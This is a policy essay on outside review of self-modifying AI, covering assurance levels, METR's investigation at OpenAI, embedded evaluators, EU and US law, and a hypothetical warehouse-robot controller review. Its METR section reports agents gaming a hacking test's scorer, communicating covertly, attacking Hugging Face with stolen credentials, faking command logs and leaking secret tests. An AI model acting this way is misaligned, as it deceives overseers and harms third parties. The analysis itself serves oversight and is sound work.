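Even when reviewers work for free, a company that picks its own can look for a lenient one and decline to invite a harsh one back. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, which would make it harder to shop around for favorable terms, and a body that inspects the auditors. They model this body on the US board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since the Enron accounting scandal.

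Publication rights determine whether anyone outside the company learns what the reviewer found. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report might reveal how to steal a model. But the company should have to justify each deletion on grounds of confidentiality, and the reviewer should be free to say that something important is missing.

The power to stop a release is much rarer, and the reported terms of the 2026 reviews don't give it to any reviewer. A reviewer can still influence a company by publishing criticism. For example, METR published an updated version of its critical review of Anthropic's February risk report because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. But this works only if the company cares about the criticism, whereas the FDA can refuse to authorize a medical device.

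Finally, a reviewer may depend on the developer's models or tools. A reviewer who uses the developer's model to analyze the evidence risks sharing its blind spots, as any AI reviewer does. A problem specific to self-modification is that tests sent through the developer's servers could end up in the next version's training data and would then no longer be sealed. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the tests without the auditor's consent. They also advise auditors to plant distinctive text in the tests and later check whether a model has learned it.

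### What each kind of access can answer

Suppose a model rewrites part of the code that trains its successor, and the company adopts the rewrite. What outside reviewers can learn about the change depends on the access the company gives them.

| Access | What the reviewer can ask | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access to the successor | Does it break rules or help with dangerous tasks when tested? | Whether the rewrite caused the behavior |
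| Black-box access to both models, with safety filters on and off | Did behavior get worse, and are the filters hiding it? | Whether either model recognized the test |
| White-box access | Do the model's internals suggest that it is holding back, and does brief retraining bring out hidden abilities? | Who drafted the rewrite and who checked it |
| Records | What exactly changed, which tests did it pass, and which other models used it? | Whether the records are complete |
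| Staff interviews | Did the engineer who approved the rewrite actually read it? | What staff don't know or won't say |

Black-box access is more informative if it includes the model's written reasoning. OpenAI gave METR the unedited reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a version of the model without its usual safeguards. METR found that the model had cheated on one task by hiding code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure, because the result depended heavily on how METR counted it.

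Reviewers need more access to explain why a model misbehaves. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. For a deeper investigation, the developer could retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behavior disappears. The developer could test the rewritten training code the same way, by training one model with the rewrite and one without it, though this would be extremely expensive at full scale.

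An auditor with deep access can still be misled if it is access to the wrong model. A company may run many versions at once, including internal research models with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find the public model safe while an internal version with a riskier harness is editing the company's code. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the whole company.

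### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and independence into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What it could detect | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safety measures | Practice that differs from the documents, and any deliberate concealment |
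| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence, and selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample, and hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, plus any record, process or relevant employee | Most concealment, and undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system or the hardware |
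| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and sample chips to take apart | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody yet knows about |

An AAL-1 auditor could test the successor model but would have to rely on the company's account of how the training code had changed. At AAL-2, the auditor could examine the approval record for the change and interview the person who signed it, if the change was in the sample. An AAL-3 auditor could watch the training run as it happened.

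The higher levels also require more independence. AAL-2 requires a waiting period before people move between the auditor and the company, and at AAL-3 someone other than the company must pay for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if investment began soon. AAL-2 seems to be the lowest useful level for self-modification, because it is the first at which auditors check whether the company follows its own review procedure.

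An outside team can't read every change at a company that merges thousands a month, but it can examine the procedure for approving changes, test a sample, and specify which kinds of change would invalidate its findings. Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring to detect such changes and an automatic downgrade of the certificate when one occurs. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger the downgrade.

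### What METR could and could not establish at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of an outside investigation concerns a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, but an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents assigned those programs looked for ways to cheat.

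According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the review, including one added at OpenAI's request. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and they spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth.

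On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they objected that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196. To check its coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. Other reviewers could use this method to test a company's selection of evidence against a second set of records.

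The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset.

The investigation's scope excluded several of the most important questions for an overseer, including how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. One researcher said that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they obeyed requests from strangers on the message board. If so, a successor trained the same way might also obey such requests, but the investigators could not pursue this.

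They also depended on an OpenAI model. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed them, although the same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The analyses were sometimes biased toward the attackers. One attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch any analyst lying but could not rule it out.

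The records were not fully secure. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator control of a system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the messages the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages significantly, but a reviewer of a self-modifying system needs logs that the system cannot edit.

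OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. The investigation provides good evidence of what the agents did, but almost none about whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

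### What came of the embedded evaluators?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced its plan for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-level access. On September 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's first choice of reviewer shows why it matters how reviewers are chosen and paid. It named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

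In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. This followed a dispute over how much control Anthropic and OpenAI would have over publication. Under the resulting terms, METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The architecture exclusion could matter for self-modification, because a system might propose changing its own architecture.

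Anthropic gives only some outside evaluators these terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

Using its access, METR reported in November that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR's figure is more worrying than the Claude Opus 5.5 system card's finding of no sustained doubling due to AI alone, but the two don't contradict each other, because METR's figure includes other causes. Readers can't fully check the figure, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks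 and, according to METR, some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk are also missing.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Goodfire will analyze models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an independent reviewer.

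In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Apollo's terms support him. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

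These teams are also tiny compared with the companies. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). A small team can still find serious problems if it picks its targets well. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But we can infer little from their success about the parts of the company they did not reach.

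### Do any rules cover changes before release?

The law mostly leaves it to companies to arrange outside review of changes made inside their laboratories. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its new assessments, which focus on models during training and internal use, support its commitments under the accord. But no court could order OpenAI to continue them based on the accord.

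Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider has given insufficient information or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model, including source code, and fine a provider that refuses. Its enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore ask about rewritten training code after a company releases a model trained with it, but probably not while the company uses the code only for internal research models.

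Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to assess serious risks during development as well. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The developers write these assessments themselves, and the law doesn't require an outside audit. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with the state and would give the public a way to report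 misconduct by auditors. Neither bill, as introduced, would require developers to submit internal changes for review.

Voluntary reviews have gone further than these laws require. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a fixed period. In its November update to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI argued that the law should require AI companies to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement. Such reports would alert outsiders to a rapid increase in self-modification, but wouldn't show whether any particular change was safe.

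### Should outside review be mandatory?

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI per day in October 2026, at list prices, and 400 researchers at that rate would use almost $1 million in one day. Delay is probably a bigger problem than cost, especially if a change has to wait for a reviewer. A law could limit delay by requiring advance review only for major modifications and later review of a sample of the rest.

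Companies also have good reason to worry about protecting their secrets. An auditor that works with several developers would be an attractive target for thieves and might carry ideas from one developer to another. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on company premises and company devices, as METR does at Anthropic. Technical methods can also let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far developers and auditors have tried them only on small systems.

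The objection that standards are too weak is harder to answer. Frontier AI auditing has no generally accepted criteria, and a law that required audits now might turn immature tests into a checklist that companies learn to pass. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their methods and change the scope when they find something unexpected. That makes an audit harder to game, but also makes it harder for a court or regulator to decide whether a company has passed. A sensible first law might require access, publication and a response to each finding, and wait to set pass marks until auditors have more experience.

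Critics can also argue that companies will capture their auditors. There are few experts, many of them own shares in AI companies, and auditors need the companies' goodwill. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

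Mandatory review would remove that pressure, because a company could no longer avoid scrutiny by withdrawing the invitation. But a law that let each company choose and pay its auditor could create a market for lenient auditors. A public body could prevent this by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee charged to all frontier developers.

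## What can be done when the original manufacturer will not help?

When a company modifies an AI product that it did not build, a reviewer often needs facts that only the original manufacturer has, such as how much heat a motor can withstand or why a particular line of code is there. If the manufacturer won't share them, outside testing can sometimes supply them. But testing takes much longer than reading the design records, and it usually justifies only limited use of the modified product.

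### Why manufacturers refuse

Design files may contain trade secrets, and the company asking for them may be a competitor. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) warns that suppliers may stop selling components for high-risk AI systems if they find their duties to share information uncertain or excessive. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. Several CERRE members, including Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to, and such companies have an interest in keeping these duties narrow.

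A manufacturer can protect its secrets and still allow some access. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. A manufacturer could let one outside engineer read the files at its offices and take away only the answers to agreed questions.

Other manufacturers fear that helping will make them look responsible for the modification. The modifying party can offer to state in writing that the manufacturer has not endorsed the change. A manufacturer that stays silent also takes a legal risk. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that the original provider of an AI model generally isn't liable for problems that come only from how a customer uses the model, but may be liable if the provider failed to warn about known limitations.

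Sometimes the manufacturer cannot help because the engineers who know the product have left or moved to other work. A short list of questions and an offer to pay for the time may work better than a request for every file. It is also possible that the company never had the information. Schnurr gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses a model from OpenAI. The provider of such a system may not know everything about the model inside it.

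If the manufacturer is insolvent, there may be nobody to ask. A buyer can prepare by requiring escrow in the purchase contract, in which an independent firm holds the design files and releases them if the manufacturer fails.

### When a refusal comes with a warning

A manufacturer may also refuse because it knows that the change is dangerous. A refusal is little evidence of this, since a company protecting trade secrets would also refuse to share files for a harmless change. A warning is better evidence of danger, so the reviewer should ask separately whether the manufacturer will share the design files and whether it knows of any reason the change would be dangerous. The manufacturer can answer the second question without revealing much.

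A manufacturer's warning is more useful when it is specific. Engineers can test the claim that "the gearbox can crack if the motor reverses at full load," while "unauthorized modifications may cause injury" could appear in any manual. The manufacturer may have a commercial motive for the gearbox warning, such as selling its own upgrade, but the warning could still be true. The reviewer should treat cracking as a hazard until tests or calculations rule it out.

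### What can EU law compel?

Article 25(2) of the EU's AI Act will require some manufacturers to help. It covers cases where another company becomes the legally responsible provider of a high-risk AI system, for example by substantially modifying the system or by giving an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. The initial provider must then cooperate closely with the new one. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, lists three kinds of help that the initial provider must give where relevant:

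- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The duty doesn't apply if the initial provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is reasonable, because a company that sells software for writing advertisements shouldn't have to help a customer turn it into a medical device. But it also lets manufacturers avoid the duty just by adding a sentence to their terms.

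The exception seems to fit only systems that were not high-risk to begin with. Modifying an already high-risk system does not change it into a high-risk system, so the initial provider probably still has to cooperate. No court has tested this reading, because the duty has not yet taken effect. Article 25(5) also protects trade secrets, so the parties could still disagree about how much documentation is enough.

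Article 25(4) instead requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Schnurr points out that such agreements are hard to arrange for AI agents, which may call an outside web service while running. The owner of that service may not know that a high-risk system is using it.

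The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced fines for breaching either duty. The duties apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on how companies along the supply chain should divide responsibilities.

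The same regulation removed machinery from most of the Act's direct rules, so Article 25(2) would not cover a warehouse robot that the EU regulates as a machine. The European Commission must add AI safety requirements to the separate machinery rules by August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists the parts of the AI Act that those requirements must reflect, and Article 25 is not among them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticizes the removal of machinery, arguing that AI increasingly performs the function of mechanical safeguards and workers can die if it fails.

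Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also given users of connected products a right to the data those products generate, with protection for trade secrets. A robot's owner could therefore get the robot's operating records, though not its design files. A court might order the manufacturer to disclose more after an injury, but that would be too late for a safety review.

### US exemptions for repair and research

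An owner who gets no help may want to examine the product's software directly. In the United States, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits bypassing the digital locks that protect copyrighted works, including the software in products people own. The government considers exemptions every three years. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) published the current set, which took effect on October 28, 2024. The renewed exemptions last until October 2027, according to the office's *Rulemaking Proceedings Under Section 1201 of Title 17*.

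One exemption covers good-faith security research, and others cover repair. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that an earlier round had extended repair exemptions to medical devices, land and sea vehicles, and consumer devices that rely on software. In 2024 the Copyright Office considered a proposed class for the repair of commercial industrial equipment, listed in its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). But the exemption it granted covers only commercial food preparation equipment, as MLex's *US Copyright Office concludes ninth triennial without granting exemption for AI research* (2024) reports. It would apply to a restaurant's ice cream machine but not to a warehouse robot.

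Repair also differs from modification. For most devices, the exemptions define repair as restoring the product to its original specifications, with any changes the manufacturer has authorized. An AI system that drafts a new controller for its own robot is modifying the robot. Section 1201(f), a permanent exception, may be more useful. It allows a lawful user of a program to bypass a lock to learn what an independently written program needs to work with it, if that information is not readily available otherwise.

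AI researchers asked for a copyright exemption to study the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including problems such as bias, but the Copyright Office denied the request. Its general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said this was not a judgment about the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)). The researchers' main problem was that AI companies could suspend their accounts, which an exemption can't prevent.

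These exemptions remove one legal risk for a person who already has the product and the skill to examine it, but they do not require the manufacturer to do anything.

### Safe harbors for AI evaluators

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two kinds of protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. Under a legal safe harbor, AI companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, and under a technical one they would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts for testing.

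Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where many speakers supported protections for third-party AI evaluators. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said that existing law covers security testing of software but needs to explicitly cover testing for other AI risks, such as discrimination and harmful output. Deb Raji, an AI auditing researcher, said auditors lack protection against retaliation. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said researchers who find a flaw often don't know whom to tell, because a fault in one model can affect every company that builds on it.

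The main objection to safe harbors is that attackers could pose as researchers, or that careless testers could escape responsibility for the damage they cause. Brundage and colleagues therefore want safe harbors to protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and to leave no gap in liability. Such a safe harbor would help a reviewer test a product without the manufacturer's permission, but wouldn't provide any design records.

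### How aviation approves changes by outsiders

US aviation regulators have long approved modifications by companies that did not build the aircraft. A company that wants to make a major change to another manufacturer's design applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a supplemental type certificate. A change is major if it could appreciably affect the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability or other characteristics that matter for safety. The applicant must show that the altered aircraft meets the safety requirements, but it can use its own tests and analysis, so the original manufacturer can't block the change by withholding data.

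A company can also get approval to make replacement parts without the original manufacturer's drawings through a route called "test and computation". Typically, it buys several original parts, measures them, analyzes the material and tests its own version against them. The measurements show the size of the original parts but not how much variation the designer would have accepted, so the company has to justify its own limits. After approval, it must report certain failures to the FAA.

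This system can fail if the applicant doesn't understand the original design. In 1998, Swissair Flight 111 caught fire and crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. A company other than the manufacturer had installed an entertainment system under a supplemental type certificate. The crew had a switch for cutting power to the cabin if they smelled smoke, but it didn't control the circuit that powered the entertainment system.

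Canada's Transportation Safety Board found damage from electrical arcing on one of the system's cables, but could not establish that this cable had started the fire. It also found that the approval process had not ensured that the people assessing the installation knew enough about that type of aircraft. A reviewer of a self-modifying system runs the same risk, because testing the new part alone may not show what the rest of the machine requires of it.

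### Medical devices and the Argus II

The FDA distinguishes servicing a device from remanufacturing it. Under its 2024 guidance, *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices*, a servicer returns a device to its original performance and safety specifications. A remanufacturer significantly changes those specifications or the device's intended use, and takes on a manufacturer's regulatory duties. The FDA considers many software changes likely to be remanufacturing, but not the installation of the manufacturer's own updates. Anyone who adopted an AI system's rewrite of a device's control software would therefore probably become a remanufacturer.

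This distinction doesn't help patients when a manufacturer stops supporting their device. The Argus II was a retinal implant that gave some blind people limited vision, using a camera on glasses and a small computer that the patient carried. More than 350 people received one. Its maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020.

In 2022, the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that patients were struggling to get repairs and information. One patient's doctors wanted to give him an MRI scan but could not get guidance from the company, so they used a CT scan instead. Independent engineers might have built a replacement for the external computer, but they could not have safely tested on a patient whether the implant tolerated an MRI machine. The design records for products like this should be secured before the first sale.

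### The dispute over Google's chip-placement method

A reviewer who rebuilds the missing parts of a system may test something different from the original. Google and its critics disagree about whether this happened with the company's method for designing chips. In *Nature* in 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described an AI system that places the large blocks of a chip, such as its memory. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google later released code for the method, but not the confidential TPU designs it had used for training.

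A group at the University of California San Diego, including Cheng and Kahng, tried to reproduce Google's results. They said important parts of the public code were missing or unreadable, and wrote their own versions. In 2023 they reported that older methods, commercial software and human experts usually did better than Google's method.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the group had not run the method as the *Nature* paper described. The group had not first trained the system on other chip designs, a step Google considers essential, and had used much less computing power. According to Google, the public code was enough to reproduce the method, and outsiders could have trained it on their own designs.

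The San Diego group said it could not repeat the original training without Google's data. It also noted that Google's own documentation reported comparable or better results on one public design without the earlier training. *Nature* investigated and kept the paper. In 2024, Google released a version of the system already trained on 20 TPU blocks.

The failed replication is therefore weak evidence that the method doesn't work for Google. Google's success with its own chips also does little to show that the method beats the alternatives elsewhere. Publishing the training designs would have settled much of the argument, but they were valuable secrets. A safety reviewer doesn't have to settle it, because engineers can check a finished layout against the intended circuit and the factory's rules, whatever method produced it.

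### A hypothetical warehouse robot

Suppose a company has 20 robots that carry shelves around a warehouse. To save energy, the AI system that runs them drafts a new motor controller, the software that sets how much current goes to the wheels. The robots' maker declines to share its design files but gives no warning about the change. The warehouse company, which is the modifying party, hires an independent engineering firm to review the draft.

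The engineers first run several robots with the old controller and record stopping distances, motor temperatures and currents under light and heavy loads. These measurements partly replace the missing specification. If the old controller never sent more than 40 amps to a motor, the engineers can hold the new one to the same limit. But the motors are only known to have withstood 40 amps, and the old controller may contain protections that the measurements never triggered, such as a lower limit when the battery is cold.

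The company should also keep a working copy of the old controller. If a robot swerves with the new controller, the engineers can repeat the run with the old one to tell whether the fault came from the original or from the change. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the original version of a modified AI model for the same reason.

Next, the engineers test how the controller exchanges signals with the rest of the robot. They delay, remove and corrupt the incoming signals one at a time to see what happens. They also compare the two controllers' outgoing signals. The old controller might send the brakes a message every tenth of a second to confirm that it is still working. The new controller might leave this message out because it plays no part in driving the wheels. The brakes could then lose their only way to detect that the controller has crashed, a problem that testing the controller on its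 own would not reveal.

The robots also need a separate safety cut-off, a device that disconnects the motors and applies the brakes if a robot goes too fast or gets too close to a person. It should have its own sensors and power supply, and the AI system must not be able to change its software. To set the trigger distance, the engineers need to know how far a robot travels before it stops:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

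Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the delay before braking starts and $a$ is the deceleration. At 1.5 meters per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 meters per second squared, the robot stops in 1.05 meters. If dust on the floor halves the deceleration, it needs 1.8 meters, so a cut-off set for a clean floor would act too late.

Next, the engineers test the two controllers side by side. At first the old controller drives while the new one receives the same signals, and the engineers compare their commands. This is safe but incomplete, because it doesn't show how the new controller responds to the results of its own commands. The engineers then let the new controller drive ten robots in a closed area while the other ten use the old one on the same routes. Halfway through, they swap the controllers so that differences between individual robots don't distort the comparison.

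If the trials go well, the reviewer can approve restricted use. The robots might operate only in aisles without people, at no more than 0.5 meters per second. A robot moving at a third of its original speed has a ninth of the energy in a collision. The approval should expire on a fixed date and cover only the exact version tested.

### How much testing replaces the design files?

Suppose the reviewer wants 95% confidence that the new controller fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours. If failures occur at a constant average rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The trial has to be long enough that a controller with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 hours would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

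$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{1/10{,}000} = 30{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

One robot would have to run nonstop for almost three and a half years. Twenty robots working 16 hours a day would take about three months, if all of them used the new controller. If one dangerous failure occurs during the trial, the required total rises to about 47,000 hours. If the engineers change the controller to fix the fault, they can no longer assume that the earlier hours count and may have to start again.

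Even a successful trial would establish only modest safety. The 20 robots would run for about 117,000 hours a year, so at a failure rate just under the limit they could have almost 12 dangerous failures in that time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million hours would take 3 million hours of operation, or more than 25 years with these robots.

The separate cut-off is much easier to test because engineers can trigger it deliberately. After about 3,000 successful stops in a row, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. The tests take 50 hours at one a minute. If the cut-off's failures are unrelated to the controller's, together they would allow less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, or about one in 85 years for this warehouse. This figure combines two 95% results, so the overall confidence is at least 90%.

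The assumption that the failures are unrelated needs a separate check, since a slippery floor could cause both the controller and the cut-off to fail. The assumption of a constant failure rate can also be wrong. If the new controller slowly wears out the gearbox, the first failures might come after 5,000 hours of use, but each robot runs for only 1,500 hours in the three-month trial. A summer trial would also not test how the robots work with cold batteries.

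With the design files, the engineers could look up the gearbox's load limit and calculate whether the new controller exceeds it. They could also read the old controller's code to find the protection for cold batteries. They would still run trials, but mainly to check the calculations rather than to search for unknown hazards.

### When should the reviewer refuse?

The reviewer should refuse to approve the controller if the maker has described a specific hazard that nobody can rule out, if the cut-off depends on the software that the AI system changed, or if the company can't restore the old controller. A cut-off also doesn't help where stopping is dangerous, as with a hospital ventilator.

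Testing can't justify a change either if even one failure would be unacceptable and the required failure rate is too low to demonstrate in a reasonable time. The reviewer should then require design evidence, a proof or a different design. Commercial pressure doesn't change this. If the warehouse company needs the robots to work at full speed among people next week, it should still keep using the old controller.

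Refusing a change can also be risky, because the old version may be getting more dangerous. If the maker has gone out of business and left a known security flaw unfixed, an imperfect repair may be safer than no repair. The reviewer should compare the risk of the change with the risk of continuing without it, and also consider retiring the product.

### Closed models and public weights

How much a reviewer can do without the manufacturer also depends on whether the model is available only over the internet or has public weights.

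| Question | Closed model reached over the internet | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer keep the original for comparison? | Only while the maker keeps that version available | Yes, by saving a copy |
| Can the reviewer inspect the internals? | Only with the maker's help | Yes |
| Can the maker stop the testing? | Yes, by closing the account | Not in practice, once the reviewer has a copy |
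| What happens if the maker goes out of business? | The model may stop working | The copy still works, but fixes may stop |

A company that builds on a closed model can't be sure that the model it tested is the one it will get next month. It can request a version that will not change, run the same tests every day, and have its software stop or switch to a backup if the results change. These tests can reveal a change in behavior but not its cause. If a cloud company hosts the model, the customer may have no contract with the maker and so no direct way to demand an explanation.

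When a model's weights are public, reviewers can run unlimited tests on their own and retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. But without the design records, they usually can't find out what data the developer used or which failures it saw in its own tests. Public weights also make it easier for anyone to remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

The warehouse company may be able to avoid this problem if a closed model drafted the motor controller but plays no part in running it, because the engineers can then examine and test the controller without knowing the model's internals. But if the robots also call that model while they are moving, the company depends on a component that its maker can change at any time, so the cut-off has to work without the model.

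## Who is responsible for a system that redesigned itself?

Suppose the warehouse company's robots start using the new motor controller, and one hits a visitor. An AI system wrote the controller, so no person chose the line of code that caused the accident. Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to blame anyone in such a case. The law is clearer, because it mainly covers who must pay the visitor and who must keep the product safe.

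### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn during use can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual tells operators how the machine will behave, so they answer for how they use it. If it doesn't behave as specified, the manufacturer answers.
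3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in response to surroundings that nobody can fully predict. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can foresee what it will do.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it works too fast, has information that they lack or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

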